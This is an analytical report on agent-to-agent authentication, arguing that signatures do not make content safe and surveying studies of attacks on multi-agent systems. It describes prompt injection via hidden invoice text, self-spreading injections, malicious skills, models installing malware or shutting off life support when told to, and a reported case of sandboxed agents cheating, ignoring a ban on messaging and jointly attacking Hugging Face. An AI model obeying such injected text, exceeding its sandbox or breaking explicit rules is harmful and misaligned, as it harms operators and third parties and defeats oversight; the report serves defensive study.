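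Finally, the bank verifies the payment order itself with pk₂. Without this check, anyone who had seen the chain could copy and use it. King and colleagues require such proof of possession and recommend credentials that last only hours or days.

They also allow a simpler arrangement, in which a central server signs one token that names the user and, in an "act" field, the agent acting for the user. The receiver verifies only one signature, but it relies on the server for everything in the token, so an attacker who controls the server can forge a delegation from the user. In a chain, the attacker would need the user's own key to do this.

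Each link proves that the holder of one key gave a certain authority to the holder of another. The director's link is evidence that a person made a decision. The approval agent's link is evidence that its runtime signed a grant, whose terms may come from a model that has just read a falsified record. In the invoice example, the bank would find every link valid and the $6,000 within the limit, because the scope names an invoice and an amount but no account. Chen and colleagues report that several recent designs for agents sign the scope of an authorization, a transaction or a tool call, but not what the user asked for. One of these designs, HDP, signs each hop with Ed25519.

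### Non-repudiation when a runtime holds the key

When a person signs a contract, others usually take the signature as evidence that the person knew its contents. Davis quotes a design rule by Martín Abadi and Roger Needham that allows a similar inference in network protocols. A principal that signs a message before encrypting it presumably knows the content, but one that signs an already encrypted message may not. Agent runtimes don't fit this rule. The intake agent's runtime signs readable text, but no part of the runtime checks whether the account number is right.

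Non-repudiation ties an agent's message to a key, but it does not show that anyone used judgment in sending the message. To hold the operator to the message, an outsider also needs evidence that nobody else could use the key, and a contract or law that makes the operator responsible for what its agent signs.

Evidence about who used the key is hard to get. AWS recommends keeping the private key in a service that signs on request and never releases the key. An intruder who takes over the runtime can't copy the key, but can still ask the service to sign any message. The resulting signature looks the same as a legitimate one, so AWS also recommends alarms for unusual signing activity.

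A signature also doesn't prove when a message was signed, because the signer writes the time of issue. A thief who steals a key in March can sign a message dated February, and an owner who regrets a February message can claim that a thief wrote it. If an independent, tamper-evident log recorded the message in February, it would show that the message was signed before the theft. King and colleagues include such a log as an option in their framework.

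Chapman's proposal builds the public key into the agent's identifier so that evidence can still be checked years later. Anyone can then verify an old message offline, even after the issuer's service has shut down. But someone checking offline can't find out whether the owner has since reported the key stolen. Changing the key also changes the identifier, whereas King and colleagues want an agent to keep the same identifier when its keys change.

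Signatures would still help whoever investigates the missing $6,000. They show that the wrong account number was already in the record when the intake agent's runtime signed it, so nobody inserted it on the way to the payment agent. If the runtime had also put a digest of the invoice file into the signed record, the investigators could identify the exact file and find the white text in it. The intake agent's operator couldn't plausibly deny the record but could reply that the model had been misled, and the signature wouldn't show whether that is true.

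## Why knowing the sender does not show that the content is safe

The signature on the intake agent's record would have verified just as well if the account number had been right. The argument behind this is short:

1. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes.
2. The agent's runtime signs whatever record the model writes.
3. What the model writes depends on everything in its input.
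4. An attacker can write part of that input.

It follows that a message with a valid signature may contain content that an attacker chose.

A sound signature scheme guarantees the first premise, as long as the receiver has the right public key. The other premises depend on how the operator builds and uses the agent. A runtime could check the account number against a list of known suppliers before signing, and its signature would then be evidence that the number was on the list. If an agent read only text from its own operator, outsiders could not manipulate it through its input, although it could still make mistakes. But an agent that processes invoices has to read what suppliers send.

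An attacker can influence an agent without planting an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the examples of a research paper whose self-promotional language biases a reviewing agent in its favor, and of product reviews that lead a shopping agent to make a poor purchase. Even if a filter removed every command from the invoice, the attacker would still have some influence over the record.

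The argument shows that signed content can be false, but not how often. If the runtime signs every record the model writes, correct and wrong records all get valid signatures, so the signature doesn't change how likely one of those records is to be correct. If one in a hundred of the intake agent's records has a wrong account number, then so does one in a hundred of its validly signed records.

Several recent papers on agents reach the same conclusion. According to *PCM* (2026), which proposes that agents attach evidence to their claims, authenticating the channel doesn't help because "the sender is the very party whose claims are in doubt". *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) describes experiments on systems that check a proof of authorization before every action. The check rejects all invalid proofs, but compromised signers can still supply false claims that satisfy the policy.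 Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent system into seven layers and offers a theorem that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack confined to another. The hidden line in the invoice was such an attack.

### The logic of authentication

Security researchers had a precise way to describe this gap long before language models. Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, set out rules for what one party is entitled to believe after receiving a message from another. The system is now known as BAN logic, after their initials. Write P and Q for two principals and X for a statement. The rules use these expressions:

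- "P believes X" means that P may act as though X is true.
- "Q said X" means that Q at some time sent a message that included X.
- "X is fresh" means that nobody sent X in any message before the present run of the protocol.
- "Q controls X" means that Q is an authority on X, whom others should trust on the matter.

"Believes" is a technical term here, so using it for an agent doesn't imply that a language model has beliefs. Syverson and Cervesato (2001) point out in *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* that a principal in the logic can even "believe" a random number.

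Three rules lead from a signed message to its content:

| Rule | What P needs | What P may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Message meaning | P believes that K is Q's public key, and P sees X signed with the matching private key. | P believes that Q said X. |
| Nonce verification | P believes that X is fresh and that Q said X. | P believes that Q believes X. |
| Jurisdiction | P believes that Q controls X and that Q believes X. | P believes X. |

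The payment agent's runtime has the intake agent's public key, and the signature verifies, so the intake agent said "Oakline's account number is 88213045". The record has a new identifier and a recent time of issue. The logic counts a whole message as fresh if any part of it is, so the payment agent may also conclude that the intake agent believes the statement.

To conclude that X is true, the payment agent also needs the premise that the intake agent controls X, meaning that the intake agent's word is enough to settle where a supplier banks. The signature, certificate and handshake don't provide this premise. Someone at the company would have to decide to accept it, and that would be a bad decision.

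This premise is easier to justify in the protocols that the logic was made for. In Kerberos, a system for logging in to network services, a central server creates a key for two parties and sends it to them. Burrows and colleagues assume that the server controls statements about which keys are good, which is reasonable because the server has just made the key. Syverson and Cervesato stress that this kind of assumption is strong, because if Q controls X, then Q cannot be mistaken in asserting X.

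A principal can be an authority on facts it creates, but most can be wrong about facts they only report. When the approval agent says that it approves invoice 4471, that statement makes the invoice approved, so the payment agent can rely on it. The payment agent can't rely on the intake agent in the same way for Oakline's account number, because only Oakline decides where it banks and the intake agent just copies the number from a file.

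### Misled agents and lying agents

A message from a misled agent satisfies the nonce-verification rule but not the jurisdiction rule. The intake agent acts as though the attacker's number were Oakline's, so in the logic's sense it believes that the number is Oakline's. That belief is false, and the agent was never an authority on Oakline's number.

If an agent is compromised, the reasoning can fail at an earlier step. Suppose an attacker controls the intake agent's software and makes it send a number that its own records show is false. The agent then says X without believing X, but the nonce-verification rule leads the payment agent to conclude that the intake agent believes X. The rule works only because Burrows and colleagues assume that every principal believes what it says. They state that they do not try to deal with an untrustworthy principal.

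Knowing who sent a message doesn't show that the message is recent. Burrows and colleagues found this problem in an early handshake for the Andrew file system. The server's last message delivered a new key but contained nothing the client could recognize as fresh, so the client could conclude only that the server had once said the key was good. An attacker who had obtained an old key could replay the message that delivered it and then impersonate the server.

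The assumption of honesty didn't last long. Abadi and Tuttle (1991), in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, argued that it was unreasonable, partly because some sound protocols require a principal to forward messages that it doesn't necessarily believe. Their revised logic replaces the last two rules:

- If X is fresh and Q said X, then Q says X, meaning that Q has sent X during the present run.
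- If Q controls X and Q says X, then X is true.

Freshness now shows only that a statement is recent, not that the sender believes it. The word "controls" has to cover both honesty and accuracy, so lying and misled agents both fail at the same point. This version suits AI agents better because a receiver usually can't tell a lie from an error. The operator has to decide which statements to accept on each agent's word alone.

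Abadi and Tuttle also introduce a way to mark content as forwarded. A principal that sends X with this mark isn't treated as having said X, but if it never received X, it is held responsible for the content.

An intake agent could make a similar distinction by stating that the invoice file with a certain digest gives Oakline's account number as 88213045, rather than stating the number as fact. That statement is true, and the payment agent can see from it that the number comes from the invoice and that nobody has confirmed it. Ordinary code can check that the quoted number appears in the file, but the attacker's number would pass because the hidden line is in the file too. Chen and colleagues, whose system ties each of the user's requirements to a quotation, likewise conclude that verbatim provenance is necessary but not sufficient.

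### Five properties of a message

People who call a message "trusted" may mean any of five properties. Each message in the last column of this table has the property in its row and those above it, but lacks the one in the next row.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The named agent sent the message. | The intake agent signs only its name and the task number. A relay changes the amount, which the signature doesn't cover, from $6,000 to $60,000. |
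| Integrity | Nobody has changed the message since the agent sent or signed it. | The intake agent signs an order to pay invoice 4471, and the order arrives unchanged. But the intake agent has no authority to order payments. |
| Authorization | The agent may have this action carried out. | The approval agent, which may approve up to $10,000, approves a payment of $6,000 and gives the attacker's account as Oakline's. |
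| Truth | What the message says is correct. | The approval agent approves $6,000 for chairs that Oakline delivered, and gives the right account. But an employee paid the bill by hand last week. |
| Safety | Acting on the message causes no harm. | The same approval for a bill that nobody has paid yet has all five properties. |

Authenticity and integrity are hard to separate in practice. Shirey (2007) explains in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* that nobody can verify the source of data that was altered in transit. Strictly speaking, the receiver in the first example has authenticated only what the signature covers.

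Shirey's definition of data integrity covers whether data values have stayed the same. It explicitly excludes the information that the values represent and the trustworthiness of their source. The glossary has a term for accurate information, "correctness integrity", but Shirey warns that the term is neither well known nor precisely defined. A vendor who promises "message integrity" is almost certainly promising that the values won't change unnoticed.

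A signature gives the receiver a name to look up in its list of permissions, but the receiver also has to know exactly what action the permission covers. *PCM* describes a person who approves a tool call named "refund-81-approved". The approval may be genuine, but the name does not show what the call did, and the call may only have read a file.

Permission doesn't imply safety either. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that keep their full permissions after bad input has corrupted their understanding of the task. The same permission to read email lets an agent summarize meeting notes or extract password-reset links.

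A message can also be true and safe to act on when its sender is unknown. An anonymous caller who warns the company that Oakline's account number looks wrong may be telling the truth, and the company can safely hold the payment while someone checks.

### Signatures as a deterrent

One could object that signing gives operators an incentive to be honest. A signature makes misconduct traceable, so an operator who signs false invoices risks losing customers or ending up in court. Signed messages should therefore be more reliable than unsigned ones, even if a signature proves nothing about their content.

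This is a good reason to require signatures from other companies. It discourages operators from lying, and if contracts hold them responsible for their agents' mistakes, it also gives them a reason to protect those agents from injected text. But a signature requirement doesn't deter the person who hid the line in the invoice, because that person didn't sign anything.

Requiring the supplier to sign its invoices might not help. In the example, the attacker changed the file before the supplier sent it, so the supplier's signature would also have been valid. Investigators could trace the file to the supplier, but they might still not find the attacker, and the $6,000 would already be gone.

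### The same limit in other software

A second objection is that none of this is special to AI. A bank's server can authenticate itself and still show a customer the wrong balance. The organizations that issue web certificates have long admitted this limit. The CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4* covers extended validation certificates, which identify the legal entity behind a website. It states that such a certificate concerns only the subject's identity, not its behavior, and gives no assurance that the subject is honest or "safe" to do business with.

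The objection is right that BAN logic applies to an accounting program exactly as it does to an agent. An accounting program will also copy a wrong account number if someone types it into the right field.

A known identity implies more about the behavior of conventional software than about that of an AI agent. With conventional software, an operator can often trace the name in a certificate to a particular version of a program, which its developers have reviewed and tested. If that program takes the account number from a fixed field in an electronic invoice, no wording in the comments field can make it use another number. An operator who knows which program sent a record therefore knows a good deal about how the record was produced.

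When a language model processes the invoice, a sentence anywhere in it may affect any field of the record. The operator can still verify which software is running, with remote attestation if necessary, but can infer much less from that about what the software will write next. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that conventional access control grants privileges to an authenticated program on the assumption that it will follow its defined business logic, which agents don't reliably do.

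*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* describes the property an agent would need to match the conventional program. The agent's decision should depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data, so that an attacker can't alter it by changing the rest. The way the fixed-field program is built guarantees this for everything outside the field. An operator can test an agent for this property, but an agent that passes could still fail on wording that nobody has tried.

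### A reviewer that signs

If the problem is that the runtime signs whatever the model writes, the company could have a trusted reviewer sign instead. The reviewer would inspect each record and sign only those that were safe to act on. A valid signature would then mean that the record had passed review.

This does change the argument, because the runtime no longer signs everything. The value of the new signature depends entirely on the review. In BAN logic terms, the company now needs a reason to treat the reviewer as an authority on account numbers.

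A second language model's approval is a poor reason to trust the invoice, because that model reads the same hidden line. Adding more reviewers doesn't help much if they all rely on the same invoice. Chen and colleagues tested a system in which a model decided whether an agent's final action could go ahead. Under attack, the system committed violations 20.1 percentage points more often than when ordinary code enforced signed requirements (uncertainty interval 11.1 to 29.9 points). With the model deciding, fewer actions met the user's requirements, and the cost was about the same.

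A person can do better, depending on what they look at. An employee who compares the record with the visible page of the invoice will notice two different account numbers, but won't if they see only "Approve invoice 4471?" People are also authorities on some matters, especially what they want. Chen and colleagues suggest having users confirm the requirements that a model has extracted from their request before the runtime signs them. This is a sound use of a signature because the user controls the statement being signed.

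Shi and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt reviewers in general by proving that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever exceed its permissions. For example, an agent could be instructed to run another program and delete critical files if and only if that program finishes. A perfect reviewer of agents could then determine whether any given program will finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

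The proof rules out a perfect judge of all agents in all situations, but the company only needs to know whether one account number belongs to one supplier. A program can look that up in a supplier file that nothing in the invoice can change. A reviewer is worth having only if it has a source of information like this, which the attacker doesn't control. Similarly, nobody has to predict whether an agent will try to delete critical files, because the runtime can refuse the deletion when the model requests it.

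### How much harmful content verification removes

The most practical objection is that authentication can be useful without being perfect. If it blocks forged messages, fewer harmful messages get through, so a message that an agent accepts is more likely to be safe.

Many agent systems have a lot to gain from authentication. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that communication between agents typically lacks cryptographic authentication. Agents often identify one another from the conversation and from descriptions of their roles, which an attacker can fake.

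An example with invented numbers shows the size of the benefit and where it stops. Suppose the payment agent receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 are forged and harmful. The other 900 are genuine, but 1% of those, or 9 messages, are also harmful because an agent made a mistake or read something misleading. In total, 109 messages, or 10.9%, are harmful.

The runtime now verifies signatures and rejects every forgery. It accepts the 900 genuine messages, 9 of which are harmful, so the harmful share of accepted messages falls from 10.9% to 1%.

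In general, if a share f of all messages is forged and harmful, and a share g of the genuine ones is harmful, the total harmful share is

f + (1 − f)g before verification, and g after it.

Verification removes f and leaves g unchanged. Better signatures can't bring the share below 1%, because the 9 remaining messages already have valid ones. Reducing it further requires a measure that affects what legitimate agents write, or a check on the content.

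The 1% figure also assumes that the attackers give up. Suppose instead that they make another 100 attempts, this time by hiding text in documents that legitimate agents process. Each document leads to one more genuine message. If a share s of the attempts succeeds and the rest do no harm, the payment agent accepts 1,000 messages, of which 9 + 100s are harmful.

| Situation | Messages accepted | Harmful | Harmful share |
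|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 1,000 | 109 | 10.9% |
| Verification, and the attackers give up | 900 | 9 | 1.0% |
| Verification, and 10% of the new attempts succeed | 1,000 | 19 | 1.9% |
| Verification, and 30% succeed | 1,000 | 39 | 3.9% |
| Verification, and all succeed | 1,000 | 109 | 10.9% |

The harmful share rises above 1% if more than 1% of the new attempts succeed. If they all succeed, the share returns to its original level, but every harmful message now has a valid signature. The switch may be easy for the attackers, because anyone can send a company an invoice, while forging a message between two agents requires access to the path between them.

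Verification can leave the company worse off if it replaces a check on content. Suppose an employee used to review all payments and caught 95% of the harmful ones. On average, between 5 and 6 of the original 109 harmful messages would get past the employee. If the company introduces signatures and gives the employee other work, 9 get through, even if the attackers give up. With both measures, fewer than one gets through on average.

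## How a legitimate agent comes to send harmful messages

Signature checks let through every harmful message with a valid signature. An attacker can get such a message sent by stealing an agent's key, altering its software, or planting text that one agent passes on to another. Some harmful messages involve no attacker, such as when an agent omits a requirement it should have passed on or its model does something harmful unprompted.

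### Stolen keys and tokens

A token is a string of characters that a service issues to a program and then accepts in place of a password. Most tokens work for anyone who has a copy, so a thief can pose as an agent without tampering with its software.

In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens to take data from companies that used Drift, an AI chatbot for business websites. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept client records, and each connection relied on a token. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, by the law firm McDermott, intruders got into the development platform of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves used the tokens from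 August 8 to at least August 18. They exported large volumes of data and searched it for passwords and for keys to other services. The campaign affected up to 700 Salesloft customers, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*.

Salesforce received valid tokens and answered the queries, so the thieves didn't need a flaw in its software. Other details of the requests looked suspicious, but a service that checks only the token ignores them. Larsen and colleagues list the thieves' network addresses, most of them exit points of the anonymity network Tor, and program names such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0".

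Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20, 12 days after the thieves' first known use of them. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two applications but didn't mention the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). The thieves had other Drift tokens too. On August 28, Google reported that they had used some of these to get into a very small number of email accounts, and it revoked those tokens as well. Any password in the exported data stayed valid until its owner changed it.

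Mutual TLS could have limited the damage if each token had worked only with Drift's private key, because the thieves would then have needed the key too. If a thief has the private key, the owner has to revoke it, and receivers have to detect the revocation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can keep using an approval that should have lapsed.

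### Altered software with a valid signature

Software publishers sign their updates so that customers can detect tampering in transit. The signature doesn't help if an attacker changes the software before the publisher signs it. In 2020, attackers who had broken into SolarWinds added a backdoor to Orion, the company's network-management program. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, up to 18,000 customers installed them, and months passed before anyone found the backdoor.

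Agents depend on outside software in the same way. Many load tools or "skills" (packages of instructions and scripts for a particular job) that other people publish. A publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, can change a tool or skill after an operator has approved it.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested how current models handle such components. They collected 253 reported incidents involving AI agents and rebuilt 96 as offline simulations. Nearly every simulation has a control version meant to lack only the element the report blamed. Five models ran each version three times, and ordinary code checked the results for harm. In the 13 simulations with a component that was malicious or had changed after approval, the models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, and in none of the control sessions.

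That was the highest rate of any cause for all five models. Injected instructions led to harm in only 0% to 28% of simulated sessions. A likely reason is that a model can sometimes recognize an injected instruction as out of place, whereas calling an installed tool is a normal part of its job. A stronger model may not help much, since GPT-5.6-sol, the flagship of its family, had the 73% rate. However, each rate is based on only about 39 sessions.

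One defense in these simulations is to approve tools by their hash. The runtime stores the hash of the version the operator approved and refuses any other. This catches a change even if it has the publisher's valid signature, but it also blocks legitimate updates until someone reviews them, and it doesn't help if the approved version was already malicious. Attestation has the same limits. If the operator takes the expected hash from the publisher's latest release, an altered release passes.

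### Prompt injection passed from agent to agent

An injection can include an instruction to copy the injection into the agent's own output, so that the next agent reads it too. *Prompt Infection* (2024) tested this on groups of agents and found that self-copying injections worked better than ordinary ones in most scenarios. As Chu observes, the agent itself relays the injection, so the attacker needs no access to the connection between agents. If the agents sign their messages, every copy has a valid signature from the agent that passed it on.

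*AgentWorm* (2026) reports 2,250 trials on OpenClaw, a deployed agent framework. A single message caused an agent to write the attacker's instructions into a file it loads at startup. After a restart, the agent followed the instructions and passed them to other agents it met. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews these results, gives a success rate of 63% for the whole chain, and 82% when the instructions arrived in a malicious skill. Filters that blocked the harmful command didn't always stop the spread, so some agents passed on instructions they couldn't carry out themselves. Warnings in the prompt cut the success rate from 65% to 37%. Running the agents in temporary sandboxes, which prevented changes to the startup file, cut it to zero.

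Because this attack changes a file, attestation could detect it if the hardware measured that file, unlike an injection that travels only in messages.

#### Do models obey other agents more readily than users?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, gave 18 models access to a computer's command line and tried to make them install malware. When a user asked, 17 of the 18 did so. When the request was hidden in a document as white text, much like the line in the chair invoice, 15 did. When one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, all 18 models installed it.

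Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. All 18 models they tested installed malware when another agent told them to, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Only one model, llama4:16x17b, had refused when the user gave the instruction, and only three had resisted when it came from a document. A model also counted as vulnerable if it installed the malware even once in up to 18 runs.

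The request also changed on the way. In the user's message and the document, the command was surrounded by pushy, suspicious-looking text. The first agent passed on only the command, and the second agent's only job was to carry out instructions. The second agent may have complied for these reasons rather than because the sender was an agent.

Passing a request along can weaken an attack. In a smaller test, three models had only a tool for checking network connections. The attack worked when it came from a user or a document but failed when another agent passed it on, because the second agent used only the network address in the request. With a more flexible tool, the attack worked on all three models again.

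No strict replication has appeared, but later experiments separate some of these factors. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model plan a harmful task and another carry out the plan. The second model received the plan either as an ordinary message or with a statement that the planner had validated and approved it.

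| Model carrying out the plan | Complied with ordinary message | Complied when told of approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 41.1% | 56.7% |

The claim of approval made two models clearly more compliant and one much less compliant, so there is no general rule that models obey their peers. Telling the second model to evaluate the task independently sharply reduced compliance. The models in this experiment had no tools and only wrote text, and another model judged whether they had complied.

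The wording of the request had a more consistent effect. When Liu and colleagues rewrote openly harmful requests as routine office work, compliance rose by 16 to 24 percentage points in GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek across a larger set of 114 scenarios. Claude showed no such effect. An agent that rephrases an attacker's request in businesslike language could make it more dangerous, although in this experiment the researchers did the rephrasing.

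*Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) tested newer models in simulations where the agent controlled life support. The attack text stayed the same while the label describing its source changed. GPT-5.6 Luna shut down life support in 16 of 16 runs when the source was labeled trusted, in 10 of 20 when it was labeled a peer, and in 4 of 17 when it was labeled untrusted. Grok 4.7 obeyed one version of the attack in all six runs with the trusted label and in none of the six with the peer label.

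Given these results, a runtime that labels a message as coming from a trusted source because its signature is valid may make the model more likely to follow an injected instruction inside. GPT-5.6 Luna almost never complied when the label contained no judgment about the source. An operator would probably do better to have the runtime identify only who signed the message.

#### Labels and track records

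An agent can also get authority it shouldn't have because of its name. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave each orchestrator four subagents, one of which had a risky goal. In some tasks they changed the labels showing each subagent's model family. In one run, an orchestrator let a subagent labeled as part of the orchestrator's own family run a malicious disk-cleaning skill, and had another subagent check the result only after the files were gone.

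Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's answer. Signed identities could expose false labels, but they wouldn't make an orchestrator weigh the answers any better. Orchestrators still acted on the risky advice 72% of the time when another subagent contradicted it, on average across 16 systems. Mao and colleagues base this average on only 760 of 27,826 runs.

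A good track record lowers scrutiny as well. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen (2026) used a game in which checking a teammate's answer costs a coin and relying on a wrong one can be fatal. Four of six models cut their checks by about 60% to 85% when a teammate was always right. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. When the teammate instead failed twice after a good start, its average was 2.5 checks, about half the original level.

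Checking less was often sensible, and the models that did so earned more in the game. But checking less also helps an attacker who compromises an agent with a long clean record, since a valid signature ties the attacker's messages to that record.

### Honest errors and lost requirements

Suppose the company's contract with Oakline makes payment due only after all forty chairs arrive, and the intake agent leaves this out of its summary. The payment agent then pays for chairs that have not arrived, although no attacker was involved and every signature is valid.

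Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, measured such losses in a simulation where agents checked bank customers for signs of money laundering. They compared a single agent with two arrangements that split the job: a pipeline, in which each agent saw only the previous agent's summary, and an orchestrator that gave work to subagents and saw only their reports. For tasks where a fact had to cross two handoffs, the table shows how many of the policy-relevant facts the agents discovered were then lost in the handoffs.

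| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent scores zero by definition because it has no handoffs. With Qwen, the orchestrator arrangement was better than the single agent at finding relevant facts, but it then lost most of them.

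The losses caused both missed checks and false alarms. In one task, the subagents' reports left out a hidden owner of the customer's business, so nobody screened that person. In another, the customer shared a name with a politically exposed person but had a different date of birth and nationality. When the reports omitted these differences, the orchestrator escalated a harmless case.

The counts are small. The models handled only 8 of 596 cases fully within policy, so most runs also failed for other reasons. The low rates for gpt-4.1-mini suggest that better models lose fewer facts. Li and Wang did not test a frontier model or other kinds of work.

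A summary can also mention a requirement without making clear that it is binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer finds that a document needs security approval before it leaves the company, and that nobody has given it. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality for later, and the next agent tries to send the document.

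Sun and colleagues studied 1,296 runs in which the reviewer had correctly identified such a problem. When the handoff deferred responsibility for the problem, 76.7% of the requirements lost their force, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of runs. Repeated summarizing weakened 97.2% of the requirements but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9% of runs. When the handoff included the requirement unchanged, the next agent never chose a forbidden action.

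These rates show what can go wrong under pressure more than how often it happens in ordinary work. The researchers designed the handoffs to test particular ways of weakening a requirement, and they told the next agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats alone. In one set of runs, simply adding an explicit stop label to the handoff cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero.

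Signatures don't reveal these losses when each agent writes and signs a new summary, but they can help if agents send the original list of requirements along with the summary. Chen and colleagues point out that if an honest relay shortens a signed list, verification fails, which reveals the loss.

### Harmful conduct without an attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were supposed to be isolated. According to Wang and colleagues, who drew on published investigations, agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and came across agents in other sandboxes. One agent opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack reached internal datasets and service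 credentials.

No outsider directed the agents, and every sender was a genuine participant in the test, so a signature check would have given no reason to reject any of the messages.

Wang and colleagues recreated the first step with 70 agents, half of which couldn't finish their task because their decryption key had gone to another agent. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without their key asked for it there. When the file listed a read-only page instead, none of the 70 agents posted. In another run, the prompt forbade messages to other workers, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway.

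Of the 72 incidents in the collection that did real-world damage, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. Most look more like honest errors than misconduct. In 23 of the 72, the agent acted on the wrong target, and in 21 it could take a drastic step without confirmation or limit. Agents went beyond their task in 10 cases and broke an explicit rule in 7. Public reports probably understate attacks, because companies notice a deleted database sooner than a copied one.

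### Which checks help

The table assumes that the operator has set up each check correctly. In every row, signatures can also help investigators later determine which key signed which message.

| Route | Mutual authentication | Signing | Attestation | Key revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key or token | Helps only if a stolen token also requires a key that the thief lacks | No help | Helps if the key or token works only from attested software | Stops the misuse once the owner discovers the theft |
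| Altered software | No help | No help if the change came before signing | Helps if the expected hash comes from a version that someone reviewed | Shuts out affected agents once someone finds the change |
| Injection passed between agents | No help | No help | Helps only if the injection changes a measured file | Shuts out known carriers, but other agents may have copies |
| Honest error or lost requirement | No help | Reveals changes to a signed original, but not the signer's own omissions | No help | Little help, because a replacement with the same model can make the same error |
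| Harmful conduct by the model | No help | No help | No help | Shuts out the agent once someone notices |

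## What signing prevented and missed in tests of agent handoffs and payments

Chen and colleagues measured how much signing helps when agents pass work to one another. They ran the same office tasks with and without signatures, attacked the agents at different points, and counted how often the final decision broke one of the user's requirements.

### How the test worked

In one task, a user asks which of three settings to turn on: administrator rights, a security review and a vendor's VPN access. The request contains two binding rules, one of which says the VPN must be off if the security review is on. It also contains some preferences, a rule from a withdrawn draft, and irrelevant remarks about topics such as an office relocation.

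Only the orchestrator reads the request, and a relay delivers its handoff to two workers and the merger. One worker proposes values for administrator rights and the review, the other proposes them for the VPN, and the merger decides. Chen and colleagues chose the preferences to favor breaking the VPN rule once an agent has lost or changed that rule.

They compared six kinds of handoff:

- **Free text:** the orchestrator summarizes the requirements and preferences in its own words.
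- **Structured list:** the orchestrator writes the same content as JSON, with one entry per requirement.
- **Structured list with a model checker:** a language model compares the final decision with the list and can reject it.
- **Checkable list:** for each requirement, the orchestrator copies the exact sentence from the request and adds a formula, such as "security_review = 1 implies vendor_vpn = 0". Ordinary code drops any entry whose quotation isn't in the request, and later tests the final decision against every formula.
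- **Signed checkable list:** the same, except that code also signs the list, and the receiving side verifies the signature before any worker starts.
- **Correct signed list:** the researchers supply the right requirements, so the orchestrator can't get them wrong.

When a check rejects a decision, the merger can repair it once. If the new decision also fails, the system does not act. An outcome counts as unsafe if the system acts on a decision that breaks a requirement in the original request.

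The main study used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 48 tasks. Each task ran once with each of the six handoffs under each of five conditions, for 1,440 runs in total. Two conditions had no attacker, though in one the relay shortened the handoff to at most 120 words. In the other three, the relay rewrote a requirement, a worker received a false notice that the user had revised the requirement, or the merger received a false note calling the requirement advisory. The table shows the percentage of unsafe outcomes.

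| Handoff | No attack | Relay summarizes | Relay rewrites a requirement | False notice to a worker | False note to the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 | 75.0 | 60.4 |
| Structured list | 56.2 | 56.2 | 91.7 | 64.6 | 52.1 |
| Structured list, model checker | 18.8 | 16.7 | 52.1 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Checkable list | 14.6 | 14.6 | 79.2 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| Signed checkable list | 14.6 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
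| Correct signed list | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Across the three attacks, unsafe outcomes fell from 69.4% with the structured list to 9.0% with the signed checkable list.

### How much of the drop came from the signature

Out of 144 attacked runs, 100 ended unsafely with the structured list, 51 with the unsigned checkable list and 13 with the signed one. Writing the requirements as formulas and checking them in code therefore prevented 49 unsafe outcomes, and signing prevented another 38, less than half of the total reduction.

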